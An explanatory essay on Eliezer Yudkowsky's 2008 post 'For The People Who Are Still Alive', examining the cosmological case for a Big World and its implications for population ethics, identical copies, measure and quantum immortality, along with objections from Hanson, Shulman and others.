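# Yudkowsky's "For The People Who Are Still Alive": creating people and helping people in a very large universe

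## The post, and its premise that everyone exists somewhere

*For The People Who Are Still Alive* is a blog post that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, published on 14 December 2008. It starts from the premise that the universe is large enough for every possible person to live somewhere in it. If so, Yudkowsky argues, deciding not to create someone here deprives nobody of existence, so we should care less about adding people and more about how well the people already here live. He put this forward tentatively, writing "I am stupid with respect to anthropics". Anthropics is reasoning about what to expect or believe given that one exists as an observer, perhaps one of many copies.

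The post appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Yudkowsky shared at the time with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky posted "Not Taking Over the World" a day later, and on 17 December he began a series on "fun theory", about what would make a long and prosperous future worth living in. The title and the last line ("For the good of all of us, except the ones who are dead") come from "Still Alive", the song that closes the 2007 video game Portal.

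The central question of population ethics is how to weigh more people against better lives. Philosophers often treat welfare, or how well a person's life goes for that person, as a number, with zero for a life neither good nor bad. According to total utilitarianism, a world is better the more welfare it contains in total, and according to average utilitarianism, the more it contains per person. A commenter under the post illustrated the difference with two worlds. Ten billion people with 10,000 units of welfare each have 100 trillion units in total, while 200 trillion people with one unit each have 200 trillion. On the total view, the second world is better, although every life in it is barely worth living. On the average view, the first is better by 10,000 to 1. The philosopher Derek Parfit used the term "Repugnant Conclusion" for the result that a large enough population of lives barely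 worth living is better than a smaller one of excellent lives.

Yudkowsky names neither theory in the post. His reason for preferring fewer and better lives comes from physics.

### Three reasons to expect a Big World

Yudkowsky uses "Big World" for a universe that is large relative to the number of possible arrangements of matter. A universe of a trillion galaxies would not qualify, because it would be far too small to contain a second copy of anyone, except by an extraordinary accident. Yudkowsky credits the cosmologist Max Tegmark with three independent reasons to think that we live in a Big World. *Parallel Universes* (Tegmark, 2003) surveys all three.

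One reason to think that everyone exists somewhere is that space may be infinite. Light has had time to reach us only from within about 4 × 10^26 metres. A region of that size is called a Hubble volume, and infinite space contains infinitely many of them.

Another is eternal inflation. Many cosmologists believe that the very early universe went through inflation, a burst of extremely rapid stretching, because this would explain why space looks so flat and uniform. In some versions of the theory, the stretching stops in some places and continues in others, so new universes form without end and ours is one of them.

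The last is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. When a quantum event has several possible outcomes, the theory's basic equation describes all of them as continuing. The older approach adds a rule that all but one disappear on measurement. Hugh Everett dropped that rule in 1957. On his account, every outcome occurs, each in a separate world, or Everett branch, that doesn't interact with the others. Yudkowsky holds that the simplest mathematics that fits the experiments "unambiguously" implies these branches.

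The reasons are less independent than he suggests. Tegmark presents infinite space as a generic prediction of inflation, so evidence against inflation would weaken both of the first two reasons. Tegmark (2009) also writes in *The Multiverse Hierarchy* that parallel universes are "not a theory, but a prediction of certain theories".

### How duplicates arise, and how far away they are

A box with four slots, each of which is either empty or holds a particle, can be filled in 2^4 = 16 ways. Someone filling boxes at random will need sixteen tries, on average, to match any given box. The same reasoning applies to a Hubble volume, which has far more slots.

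Tegmark does the count in a footnote. At temperatures below a hundred million degrees, the Pauli exclusion principle (which forbids two identical particles of this kind from sharing a state) leaves room for roughly 10^115 protons in a Hubble volume. Ours contains only about 10^80. Each slot can be full or empty, which gives N = 2^(10^115) arrangements. One has to search about N Hubble volumes to find a match, and N of them fit into a cube whose side is the cube root of N, so the nearest identical Hubble volume should lie about N^(1/3) Hubble radii away. Tegmark writes this as 10^10^115 metres, a 1 followed by 10^115 zeros. (Carried through exactly, the cube root comes to about 10^10^114, but nobody reads such figures that closely.)

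Yudkowsky gives the same number in light-years, and a commenter noticed the change of unit. The change makes no difference, because a light-year is about 10^16 metres and the conversion changes the number of zeros by only 16 out of 10^115.

For the nearest exact copy of a single person, Yudkowsky repeats Tegmark's figure of 10^10^29 metres. He attributes both distances to the count of proton slots, but Tegmark's footnote applies that count only to the larger one and offers the smaller as "a crude estimate". Tegmark also thinks this estimate is probably much too high, because random assembly is a very inefficient way to make a person, whereas planets form and life evolves by processes that operate everywhere. Our Hubble volume alone probably has at least 10^20 habitable planets.

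The premise that everyone exists somewhere requires variety as well as infinite space. If one monotonous pattern filled every region beyond our horizon, space could be infinite and still not contain a second Earth. Tegmark attributes the variety to inflation, in which quantum fluctuations set each region's starting conditions effectively at random and give every arrangement some chance of occurring.

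A commenter rightly pointed out that infinite space isn't enough: "You'd also need infinite matter, no?" Tegmark had considered an "island universe", in which all matter sits in one finite part of an infinite space and almost every Hubble volume is empty. His evidence against it is that matter is spread more evenly at larger scales, with no sign of thinning out. This comes from comparing the mass inside spheres placed at random among the galaxies. For spheres with a radius of 3 × 10^23 metres, the mass varies by about as much as its average. At 10^25 metres the variation is about 1 per cent, and near the edge of the observable universe it is about one part in 100,000.

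We can only extrapolate that the universe continues beyond what we can observe, though the extrapolation is reasonable. The philosophical essay *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe* says it would be an "un-Copernican coincidence" if we sat at the exact centre of things with nothing past the range of our telescopes. That is a reason to believe the universe extends further, but we can't infer from it how much further.

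### Hanson's doubts

Hanson made much the same complaint in the comments. He wrote that the data suggest the universe is large, but asked how they suggest that it is large relative to the possibilities. As far as he could see, the likelihood ratio was close to even. This means our observations are about as probable in a universe of a million Hubble volumes as in one of 10^10^115, so they should hardly change anyone's mind about which we live in.

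Yudkowsky replied that infinite space would certainly be large enough, since the possibilities are finite. He conceded that many-worlds might have a "mangling cutoff", a reference to Hanson's own proposal that large Everett branches disrupt very small ones, leaving no observers in them. In that case not every physical possibility would occur, but he would still expect "most possible babies" to exist. This premise is weaker than the one in the post, and it is probably all his argument needs.

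Hanson objected that measurements show space is nearly flat but cannot show that it is exactly flat. Even exactly flat space could be finite if it had an unusual topology, joining up with itself so that a traveller who kept going straight would eventually return to the start. Whether many-worlds duplicates every baby depends on how much of the local physical state has to be the same.

The last point changes the numbers enormously. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons. If all that matters is whether each is firing at a given instant, there are about 10^10^10 possible patterns, far fewer than the 10^10^115 states of a Hubble volume. Yudkowsky used this coarser standard and expected the separate branches to vastly outnumber the possible firing patterns. He called many-worlds the "strongest pillar" of a case that he now considered "pretty much a done deal".

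A large number of branches doesn't guarantee that everyone exists somewhere, because the branches could all contain the same people and differ only in the path of a stray photon. Tegmark argues that the branches do differ enough if quantum theory holds without exception. The fluctuations of the early universe would then have produced every possible set of starting conditions, each in its own branch, so the branches would contain the same range of histories as the Hubble volumes of an infinite space, even if space were finite. But this argument depends on inflation, and the case from quantum branches was supposed to be independent of it.

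Yudkowsky would in fact have preferred a finite universe. He describes himself in the post as an "infinite set atheist" and hopes that identical Hubble volumes somehow count as one, which would leave reality unimaginably large but not infinite. He adds that he is not a physicist and that the hope may be mistaken. (If the universe is infinite after all, it becomes doubtful whether its total welfare can be compared with anything.)

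### What physicists now know

Cosmologists describe the curvature of space with a number, Ω_K, which is zero if space is flat. A negative value means space is closed and therefore finite, like the surface of a sphere. A positive value means space is open, which in its simplest form makes it infinite. Inflation should have left Ω_K too close to zero for present instruments to distinguish it from zero.

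Recent measurements of Ω_K are close to zero, with a slight lean towards an open universe. The South Pole Telescope team's *SPT-3G D1* (2025) combined several measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, with galaxy maps from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI). It found Ω_K = 0.0027 ± 0.0012, which is 2.5 standard deviations from flat. The background radiation alone gave −0.0085 ± 0.0048, which leans towards a closed universe. DESI's *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) found a preference for an open universe of 2.4 standard deviations, which drops below 2 when the background data are treated differently. The later *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) found 0.0021 ± 0.0011, which the collaboration regards as consistent with a flat universe.

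Turner, Dhawan and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe*, used only supernovae and galaxy maps, without the background radiation. Their central values run from 0.22 to 0.33, about a hundred times larger than DESI's, but their error bars are also about a hundred times wider. When they kept only the more distant supernovae, the result from one of their three samples switched to a closed universe. They call the hints "not conclusive".

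None of this comes close to answering Hanson. If space is closed and Ω_K is −0.0001, a value that DESI cannot distinguish from zero, the whole universe contains something like a hundred thousand Hubble volumes. No instrument will ever measure curvature precisely enough to establish a size of 10^10^115.

The topology of space is just as uncertain. Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026), in *The Topology of the Universe*, call it a long-standing misconception that zero curvature implies infinite space. Flat space can have any of 18 topologies, including a three-dimensional version of the doughnut that is finite in every direction. If space were small enough, light from the same places would reach us by more than one route, and matching circles would appear in the background radiation on different parts of the sky. Astronomers have searched for these circles and found none, which means the shortest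 loop around space through our position is at least about 98.5 per cent of the diameter of the sphere from which that radiation reaches us. But a shorter loop could exist elsewhere, and the more elaborate statistical search with the Planck satellite covered only two topologies. A finite universe only slightly larger than the part we can see would escape every search so far. Tegmark's 2003 remark that observations had placed strong limits on such models now looks too confident.

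Surveys have asked physicists about inflation and many-worlds, though opinion polls may be weak evidence on such questions. In *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026), an open online questionnaire with 1,675 responses, 50.8 per cent chose inflation as the best explanation of the early universe's puzzles. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi, 2025) found 44 per cent at a 2024 conference on black holes. Both questions were about inflation in general, but Yudkowsky's argument needs eternal inflation. The 19.9 per cent in the larger survey who explained the constants of nature by selection within a multiverse may be a closer guide.

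Many-worlds has less support, with 11 per cent in each of those surveys. The Copenhagen interpretation, which includes the collapse rule, had 35.7 per cent in the larger one. A Nature survey with more than 1,100 responses put many-worlds at 15 per cent, according to Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* of July 2025. Only 24 per cent of all respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct. Most physicists do not accept the idea that Yudkowsky considered the strongest support for his premise, though his case for it rests on simplicity and not on its popularity.

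He could still say that any one of the three reasons is enough. If they were independent and each had an even chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right would be 87.5 per cent. If infinite space and eternal inflation are either both right or both wrong, the chance falls to 75 per cent. If many-worlds also has only a 15 per cent chance, it falls to 57.5 per cent. These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. One commenter in 2008 took roughly this position, writing that a big universe is "the way to bet" without being able to say at what odds.

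## The argument for putting people already born first

Suppose the bet pays off and every possible person does live somewhere. The argument of *For The People Who Are Still Alive* then has five steps, though Yudkowsky doesn't number them:

1. Every possible person lives somewhere in the universe.
2. So if we decline to create someone here, we deprive nobody of existence.
3. What we can affect is how large a share of each person's lives goes well.
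4. We can't hand back someone who is born here, so our region is responsible for giving them a good life.
5. So people who are already here have a stronger claim on our help than people not yet born here.

"Here" means our own Hubble volume and Everett branch.

Physics supports step 1, with the doubts already described. Step 2 follows from it only if a baby in some distant galaxy can be the same person as the baby we decided not to have. Yudkowsky assumes this. The blogger Yvain (2012) later spelled the assumption out in *Cryonics without freezers* and called it a "consequentialist" view of identity. On this view, whether someone is me depends on how closely they resemble me, not on the history that produced them. The rival view is that each person has their own essence, so even an exact duplicate is somebody else. If that is right, declining to create a child does mean that someone never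 exists, however large the universe is, and the argument fails at step 2.

Yudkowsky says step 3 seems right to him "in some raw intuitive sense", but when he asks himself whether he is sure that it makes sense, he answers "Not really." For step 4, he explains why nobody can undo a birth, but he doesn't explain why the responsibility falls on the region where the person was born. Presumably the reason is that nobody outside the region can help that person.

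### Wanting a larger share of happy selves

Step 3 draws on how Yudkowsky thinks about his own future. If many-worlds is true, he is constantly splitting into a vast number of future selves. He doesn't feel that his life gets better as their number grows, and splitting faster doesn't much appeal to him, because there are already plenty of him. He wants the largest possible proportion of his future selves to be happy.

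In practice, people already judge risks by the proportion of outcomes that are good. If an operation succeeds nine times in ten, then on many-worlds, nine-tenths of the patient's future selves will recover. A different operation with the same odds that somehow split the world into twice as many branches would be no better. Yudkowsky treats the proportion of good outcomes as their "probability" when he calculates expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by how likely it is.

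He then applies the same reasoning to babies. Each possible baby is born in many regions, some happy and some unhappy, and he thinks we should want as many of those births as possible to be in the happy ones. The analogy is weaker here because the patient's future selves all grow out of one person, who is wondering now what will happen and has reason to want good odds. But an unborn baby doesn't yet exist to wonder which region it will be born into.

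Even if we accept the analogy, it gives some support to creating people. Suppose a person lives in 1,000 regions and is happy in 900 of them. Creating one more happy copy here raises the happy share from 90 per cent to 90.01 per cent. If one of the 100 unhappy copies already lives here, making that copy happy raises the share to 90.1 per cent, ten times the increase. But if the person is happy in only 100 regions, creating a happy copy raises the share from 10 per cent to 10.09 per cent, and helping an existing unhappy one raises it to 10.1 per cent, which is almost the same increase. So step 3 strongly favours people who already exist only if most lives in the universe are going well.

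Yudkowsky partly recognised this, writing that he wasn't sure whether moral civilisations ought to create lots of happy people so that most babies born anywhere would be happy.

A commenter made a related point by imagining a mad scientist who copies Yudkowsky and tortures every copy. If the scientist makes one copy, Yudkowsky has a 50 per cent chance of finding himself a victim. If the scientist makes 1,000, the chance is 99.9 per cent. By the same reasoning, a million copies with wonderful lives would make a wonderful life almost certain. The commenter concluded that good experiences are worth multiplying. But the example supports only the narrower claim that extra copies are worth having when they improve the odds of having a good life, and Yudkowsky can accept that claim.

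### Ten times as many babies at a tenth of the quality

Yudkowsky tests the idea on a universe with 999 babies in happy regions for every one in an unhappy region. He asks whether the happy regions should create ten times as many babies, each with a tenth of the quality of life. That would change the universe from "99.9% really happy and 0.1% unhappy" to "99.99% sorta happy and 0.01% unhappy". He thinks that, on the face of it, they should not.

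He gives no figures for welfare, but suppose that a happy life is worth +10 and the unhappy one −10.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Happy babies | 999 at +10 | 9,990 at +1 |
| Unhappy babies | 1 at −10 | 1 at −10 |
| Share who are happy | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| Total welfare | 9,980 | 9,980 |
| Average welfare | 9.98 | about 1.0 |

Total utilitarianism counts the change as neutral because total welfare stays the same. Average welfare falls by nine-tenths, but the share of babies who are happy rises. Yudkowsky still rejects the change, so he can't literally want to maximise the proportion of happy people. How happy they are must matter too, which means he is talking about average welfare.

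He adds that his answer depends on "how unhappy the unhappy regions are". Creating ten times as many happy people at a tenth of the welfare spreads the same total over more people, which moves the average closer to zero. This lowers a positive average and raises a negative one. The 999 happy babies have a total welfare of 9,990, so the average is negative if the unhappy life is worse than −9,990. If that life has a welfare of −19,990, for example, the overall total is −10,000, and the change would raise the average from −10 to about −1.

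If only one life in a thousand is unhappy, that life would have to be bad enough to outweigh 999 happy ones for the total to be negative, and even a terrible life may not be that bad. If unhappy babies are common, their lives don't have to be nearly as bad. For example, if each happy life counts as +10 and each unhappy life as −10, the total is negative whenever the unhappy outnumber the happy.

Yudkowsky calls a mostly unhappy universe "a pretty unpleasant possibility" and says no more about it. When a commenter complained that this wasn't an argument, he replied that he hadn't wanted to go into the complications. These included how likely we were to get a friendly AI or one that narrowly missed being friendly, how likely a hostile AI was to simulate past people and how many it would simulate, and whether aliens would create minds that we would care about.

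Judging by averages has strange implications in an unhappy universe. The online discussion *Reframing Average Utilitarianism* gives an example: if everyone has a welfare of −10, adding people at −9 raises the average, although their lives aren't worth living either. So if most babies in the universe are miserable, step 3 implies that we should create more miserable babies here, as long as they are slightly less miserable than the rest.

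### Replacing people with happier ones

Yudkowsky also considers a society that routinely kills citizens to replace them with happier babies. If the babies would otherwise never exist, the society could at least say it was giving them the "gift of existence". But in a Big World they exist anyway, so the policy would only mean that they are born mostly into places where they have short lives without much happiness. He writes that killing someone doesn't undo their existence but "just makes their average lifespan shorter".

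The shares in step 3 explain why a Big World doesn't excuse killing as easily as it excuses not creating someone, even though the victim also lives on elsewhere. Suppose someone has a long life in each of 1,000 regions. If we kill the copy here, 999 out of 1,000 copies have long lives. If we had never created that copy, 999 out of 999 would.

A commenter answered that the policy would produce more happiness and saw no problem with short lives, noting that consciousness also ends whenever we fall asleep and Yudkowsky doesn't complain about that. Whether the commenter is right depends on what we are averaging. Suppose people live for 80 years with one unit of welfare a year. The society begins killing everyone at 40, and the people who replace them get 1.5 units a year. The average per year of life rises from 1 to 1.5, but the average per life falls from 80 to 60. Yudkowsky's remark about lifespans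 works only if we average over lives. Even then it doesn't rule the policy out, because if the new people got three units a year, they would have 120 units each by the age of 40.

In *Life Extension versus Replacement* (2011), the writer Julia Galef asked a gentler version of the question, whether it is better to give an existing person another 100 years or to create a new person who will live for 100 years. She suggested that an average utilitarian should be indifferent, because the average would be the same. That is true if the average is taken per year of life, but not if it is taken per person. If the existing person has already lived 100 years, extending their life gives one person 200 years, while creating someone new gives two people 100 years each. Jeff Kaufman counts by years in *Not Very Anti-Death*, where he writes that defeating death matters only to the extent that a longer life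 is better per year than a shorter one.

A commenter under Galef's post proposed a different reason to prefer extension, which is that someone who is alive wants to go on living, while a person who doesn't exist yet doesn't want anything. Another commenter replied with the example of a model of a new person's brain, stored on a computer that nobody has switched on. A patient in a coma has no more wishes at that moment than the model does, so present wishes can't explain why we should wake the patient but not the model. Those on the first commenter's side answered that the patient has already lived. This is close to Yudkowsky's step 4 and is supported by about as much argument.

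Galef also summarises a 2008 paper by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who examined an amended utilitarianism that penalises any outcome in which an existing person is worse off. Under this theory, replacing someone would be worse than keeping them alive, because the person who dies is made worse off, while nobody is made worse off by never being created. Arrhenius found many problems with the theory, and by Galef's account nothing workable was left.

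### Painless suicide in the unhappy branches

The reply about killing relied on counting the dead copy among the 1,000. If only survivors count, wanting a larger share of happy selves can favour killing the unhappy ones. A commenter asked whether Yudkowsky was attracted to "quantum suicide to win the lottery", a thought experiment in which someone dies painlessly in every branch where their ticket loses. The surviving selves have all won, so 100 per cent of the future selves who count are happy.

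Another commenter noticed that, by the same logic, anyone slightly unhappy should choose a painless death. The commenter answered that the selves who die may belong in the denominator when we work out the proportion.

Suppose that someone has 100 future selves, 60 with a welfare of 10 and 40 with a welfare of 4, for an average of 7.6. If the 40 less happy selves die, the average among the survivors is 10. If we count all 100, with zero for the dead, the average falls to 6, so the deaths have made things worse. Counted this way, deaths lower the average whenever the lives cut short would have been worth living, which removes the absurd result that mild unhappiness is a reason to die. Deaths can still raise the average when those lives would have been worse than nothing. If the 40 selves had faced a welfare of −4, the average would have been 4.4, and their deaths would raise it to 6.

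A commenter on Galef's post applied the same rule to whole populations by including everyone who has ever lived in the average. If 20 people are born, and ten die without any welfare while the other ten have 50 each, the average is 25. The commenter liked that this favours extending lives over replacing people. Others pointed out that under this rule, adding a worthwhile life can be a change for the worse even if it harms nobody. This would happen if someone appeared on a distant planet, had ten worthwhile years and disappeared, and everyone else had more welfare than that.

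Some people in the original thread thought the suicide argument needed no answer. One commenter compared a person to a tree of branching futures, which selective death could make happier, though thinner. Others thought that if everyone reasoned this way, each surviving group would find itself in an almost empty universe. Yudkowsky put the argument more precisely, saying that beings that cared more about their measure, meaning how much of reality they take up, would come to dominate the universe, so happier beings ought to care more about theirs. If he accepts this, it fits badly with the post, in which he was unconcerned about having more of himself.

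Yvain wrote in 2012 that quantum suicide seemed a good idea for a purely selfish person if its assumptions were known to be true, but that he might still refuse "for reasons of personal sanity".

### Shulman's objection

A commenter whom Yudkowsky called Carl rejected the conclusion that people in our own region have the stronger claim. He was almost certainly Carl Shulman, a researcher who was writing for the blog at the time. *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists posts by him there on 22 and 23 November 2008, and the foreword to the collected debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky names him as a guest contributor in late 2008.

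Shulman imagined a superintelligence that generates a plausible human mind more or less at random. In a Big World, whatever mind it produced would continue the life of some real person somewhere. The superintelligence could run trial simulations to estimate which minds exist across the universe and which of them it would do the most good to continue. It could then run vast numbers of copies, and the trials would take almost no computation by comparison. We would gain hardly any advantage from being near the superintelligence.

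He added that rare minds would take fewer resources to help than common ones. Suppose that one person has 100 copies, another has a million, and each is happy in half of them. Adding 100 happy copies would raise the rare person's happy share from 50 to 75 per cent, but the common person's only to 50.005 per cent. Shulman argued that the people around us are probably common types, since we are more likely to meet common types than rare ones. A superintelligence that cared about the share of each person's copies that are happy would therefore neglect the people around us "almost entirely" and spend its resources on rare and exotic minds.

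Yudkowsky replied that this "assumes QTI", and that things do get strange under that assumption. QTI is the quantum theory of immortality, which he described as the idea that nobody's expectations about their own future ever include death. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, a recent philosophical paper, explains it with a game of Russian roulette in which a quantum measurement decides whether the player dies instantly. The player survives in one branch and dies in the other. Because the player experiences nothing in the branch where they die, they should supposedly expect to survive. Tegmark accepts this reasoning. Sean Carroll, David Papineau and David Wallace, who also believe in many worlds, think the player should consider death just as likely as it would be in a single world governed by chance.

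The reply does weaken the part about continuing anyone's life. Suppose that all 100 copies of a person are about to die. If quantum immortality is true, a single emulation saves every one of them, because waking up as the emulation is the only thing any of them can experience next. If it is false, there is one survivor alongside 100 deaths, and the superintelligence would have to run 100 emulations to give the person even odds of surviving. Rescue would still be possible, but it would take much more computation.

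The point about rare minds holds whether or not anyone is immortal, because the example with 100 copies and a million copies involves no deaths. The point depends on giving each person's share equal importance, however many copies the person has. Yudkowsky could drop that assumption and average over all the lives in the universe instead, so that an extra happy life would count the same whether it belonged to a common person or a rare one. But he would have to give up the post's description of the choice, in which each baby has its own spread of lives and we improve that baby's chances.

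It is also unclear whether Yudkowsky can reject quantum immortality so easily. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* argues that believers in many worlds who prefer a sparse, purely physical picture can reject it only if they accept that people have essences, accept facts about value that go beyond physics, or concede that there is no fact of the matter about whether to expect survival. Yudkowsky can't accept essences, because step 2 treats a copy elsewhere as the same person. If he conceded that there is no fact of the matter, whether to expect survival would depend on which future selves he cares about. He resisted that idea in the same thread, writing that if caring settled what to expect, he could expect to win the lottery by caring only about the copies of himself who win. The paper's argument is contested, and Yudkowsky might be willing to accept facts about value that go beyond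 physics, but his short reply to Shulman needs more support than he gave it.

For now, nobody can run emulations of strangers in other galaxies, so Shulman's alternative isn't available to us. His objection matters for what a superintelligence should do. To answer it, Yudkowsky would have to rely on step 4, that the people here are our responsibility even if helping others would take fewer resources. They may well be, but this kind of responsibility doesn't depend on everyone existing somewhere, since parents are responsible for their children in a universe of any size.

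## Whether any choice matters if everyone exists anyway

Shulman assumed that a superintelligence could do some good in a Big World. The first commenter under *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, "steven", doubted that anyone could. If every possible life occurs at least once, and occurring once is all that matters, then everything that matters happens whatever we do. Yudkowsky reasons this way about births, arguing that a child we decide not to have will be born elsewhere. But each person's life has a possible happy version and a possible miserable one. By the same reasoning, we needn't try to make anyone's life go well, because the happy version exists elsewhere too.

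Another commenter thought this led "inexorably to nihilism" and suspected a mistake in the physics or, more likely, in how people were applying it.

Hanson agreed with steven and put the objection in terms of chances. If people in the past couldn't affect the total chance of Yudkowsky's existing, he asked, how can Yudkowsky affect the total chance of any particular future self existing? And if none of the total chances can change, how can the relative ones? A later commenter asked more briefly how anyone can change P(A|B), the probability of A given B, without changing P(A) or P(B). An example of P(A|B) is the chance that a life is happy given that it is yours.

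This is wrong as a general claim about probability. Suppose there are 100 lives, of which 50 are happy and ten are yours. If five of yours are happy, P(A|B) is 50 per cent. If four of your unhappy lives then swap fortunes with four happy lives of other people, it rises to 90 per cent. There are still 50 happy lives and ten of yours, but the overlap between the two groups has changed. The objection still holds because steven's assumption also rules out changes in the overlap. A happy life of yours occurs somewhere regardless, and if all that matters is whether it occurs, the number of times it occurs can't matter.

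### Amounts of existence

One commenter in the thread replied that we can't change whether a mind exists but may be able to change how much of it exists, perhaps by making more copies. The commenter admitted that this didn't seem to make much sense, but said the alternative was to give "Boltzmann brains" the same weight as ordinary people. A Boltzmann brain is a brain, complete with false memories, that forms by chance from the random motion of particles. A large enough universe contains some of them.

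Yudkowsky's post imagined a survey of the universe in which every plausible baby gets a checkmark for existing. In his first comment, steven asked what would change if people had "little continuous dials" instead. Yudkowsky answered that he called the dials the amount of "reality-fluid", to remind himself how confused he was.

For steven, reality-fluid and algorithmic complexity were different ideas. Yudkowsky uses "reality-fluid" to name something he can't yet explain, whereas steven had a definite quantity in mind. The algorithmic complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest program that produces it. steven proposed measuring how much a mind exists by the length of the shortest program that specifies a universe and then locates the mind in it. A mind with a shorter program would exist more.

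He gave no formula, but the usual one halves the weight for every extra bit, so a program of L bits gets a weight of 2^−L. Suppose a universe takes 1,000 bits to specify and has about a million places where a mind could be. Specifying one place by its number takes about 20 more bits, for a total of 1,020. If there are about a thousand copies of the mind at random places, the first will be around place 1,000, and a number of that size takes only ten bits. The total falls to 1,010 bits, and the weight rises about a thousandfold. On this measure our choices do matter, because we can raise the weight of good lives and lower the weight of bad ones.

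The proposal also explains why most minds should expect orderly surroundings. It takes fewer bits to specify a universe with simple laws and then locate a mind in it than to specify the mind from scratch. But a person with a huge arrow pointing at them is easier to locate, so they would exist more than somebody without one. steven accepted this implication, writing "So be it", but it is a serious drawback because the arrow makes no difference to anything the person feels.

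A commenter called Vladimir wanted to do without measure and treat questions about copies and identity as moral questions about which decision is good. Yudkowsky couldn't accept this, because he also needs measure to predict what will happen. If a billion of his possible future selves will see one thing and only one will see another, he should expect to see what the billion see, whatever he cares about. He also couldn't explain why he finds himself in an orderly universe by saying that he only cares about people in orderly ones. He was making this point when he talked about expecting to win the lottery by caring only about the copies who win.

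Vladimir replied that someone who cared only about winning would prepare as if they were going to win, because nothing they did would matter if they lost. That may be how such a person would act, but if ten million copies of them each order a yacht and one wins, the other 9,999,999 can't pay for theirs. Yudkowsky wanted an account of measure under which he should expect to be one of the losers.

Hanson objected that if we can increase how much one kind of mind exists relative to another, we can also talk about how much all minds exist, and can want more of everyone. We would then again have the reason for creating people that the Big World was supposed to remove.

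Yudkowsky could answer that the total amount of reality-fluid is fixed and we only decide who gets it. He later mentioned the possibility that "we're allocating reality-fluid" among people who already exist. Many-worlds seems to support this because the weights of all the branches always add up to one, but a branch can contain any number of people. If the population of a branch with half the total weight grows from 10 billion to 20 billion, the branch's weight is still a half. Yudkowsky would have to assume separately that the total for people is fixed, and he gives no argument for that.

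### Whether identical copies count

Making more copies of a person increases how much of that person exists only if identical copies count separately. Yudkowsky asks whether a mind running on a computer with three redundant processors in exact synchrony is three people or one. He then imagines a processor shaped like a flat sheet and asks whether a sheet twice as thick contains twice as much person. He also asks whether splitting the sheet and rejoining it, while keeping the halves in step, would create someone and kill them. He supposes that the answer could be yes.

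*The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* asks a similar question about 100 identical simulations of our world, running in step on separate computers. The organisation that maintains them is running out of money and could shut down all but one. The people inside would notice nothing. If identical copies count separately, 99 per cent of them would be gone, and if they don't, nothing would be lost.

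The example of a mad scientist who tortures copies of Yudkowsky shows how strong the intuition is that copies count, but it doesn't prove that they do. Yudkowsky is far more likely to be a victim if there are a thousand copies than if there is one, but only if each copy counts separately. If the thousand copies go through exactly the same torture and identical experiences count once, his chance of being a victim stays at 1 in 2, and the scientist does no further harm by making the other 999.

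In *Quantity of experience*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) independently argues that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, a view he calls Duplication, rather than one, which he calls Unification. He leaves open whether there are two persons. Under Unification, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain. In an infinite universe every possible brain state occurs anyway, so under Unification nobody could ever cause any pain or pleasure. Bostrom takes this consequence, which is very close to steven's objection, as a reason to reject Unification.

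He also argues that Unification would make it hard to learn anything from observation. The cosmic background radiation has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. In a Big World, a few observers will measure 3.1 because something has misled them, but far more will measure 2.7, so our own reading of 2.7 is good evidence. If identical experiences count only once, however, each possible experience of reading 2.7 or 3.1 occurs exactly once, and the correct readings no longer outnumber the mistaken ones. Anyone who believes in a Big World because of astronomical measurements would then have less reason to trust those measurements.

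Bostrom says a supporter of Unification might avoid these results in some other way, though he expects it to be less natural. The dials steven proposed would be one way, since they would let a single experience have more or less weight.

Bostrom found only one explicit opinion in the literature, and it opposed his own. Arnold Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, with their matching parts swapped one at a time. No single swap seems to move you across the table, but you finish at the other end, so Zuboff concluded that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there are two lumps of brain matter at every stage, each with its own experience.

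Bostrom's paper also suggests how many minds the thick sheet contains. He imagines a computer with copper wires that runs a conscious mind. If we slide a thin layer of insulation along the middle of every wire and component, then pull the halves apart, we get two computers and two experiences. Bostrom says one experience becomes two when the insulation goes in. Before that, if something blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would flow around it through the lower half, so the halves work as one. Afterwards, each half could run without the other. By this test, a sheet of double thickness contains one mind, and splitting it creates a second stream of experience even if both halves keep doing the same thing. The three processors contain three minds if each runs the whole program separately, but only one if their signals merge after every basic operation.

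Some cases fall in between. The insulation might leak, or a computer might have unreliable parts and complete a run correctly only by luck. Bostrom thinks it implausible that experience disappears at some exact level of unreliability, so he accepts fractions, such as 0.85 of a mind. A pain could fall from one unit to 0.3 without feeling any different to the person who has it. He and steven both conclude that existence comes in amounts, but for Bostrom the amount depends on how the physical system works, not on how easy the system is to find.

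### Changing the order of an infinite population

If copies count separately and space is infinite, there are infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. A commenter objected that there is then no such thing as the proportion who are happy. To see why, number the happy people H1, H2, H3 and so on, and the unhappy people U1, U2, U3 and so on. We can line them up in more than one way:

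| Order | Share who are happy |
|---|---|
| H1 U1 H2 U2 H3 U3 … | 1 in 2 |
| H1 H2 U1 H3 H4 U2 … | 2 in 3 |

Both rows contain exactly the same people. U1,000 moves from place 2,000 to place 3,000, but nobody is left out, because there are infinitely many happy and unhappy people. If we put 999 happy people before each unhappy one, the share of happy people would be 99.9 per cent. The share depends on the order, so Yudkowsky's comparison of 99.9 with 99.99 per cent means nothing until we choose one.

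The natural choice is to count people by their positions in space. We could draw a sphere around the Earth, calculate the share of people inside it who are happy, and let the sphere grow. If the universe is much the same everywhere, the share approaches a definite number. But no finite act can change that number. Making one unhappy person happy raises the share by one in a thousand when the sphere contains a thousand people and by one in a billion when it contains a billion, so the increase approaches zero as the sphere grows.

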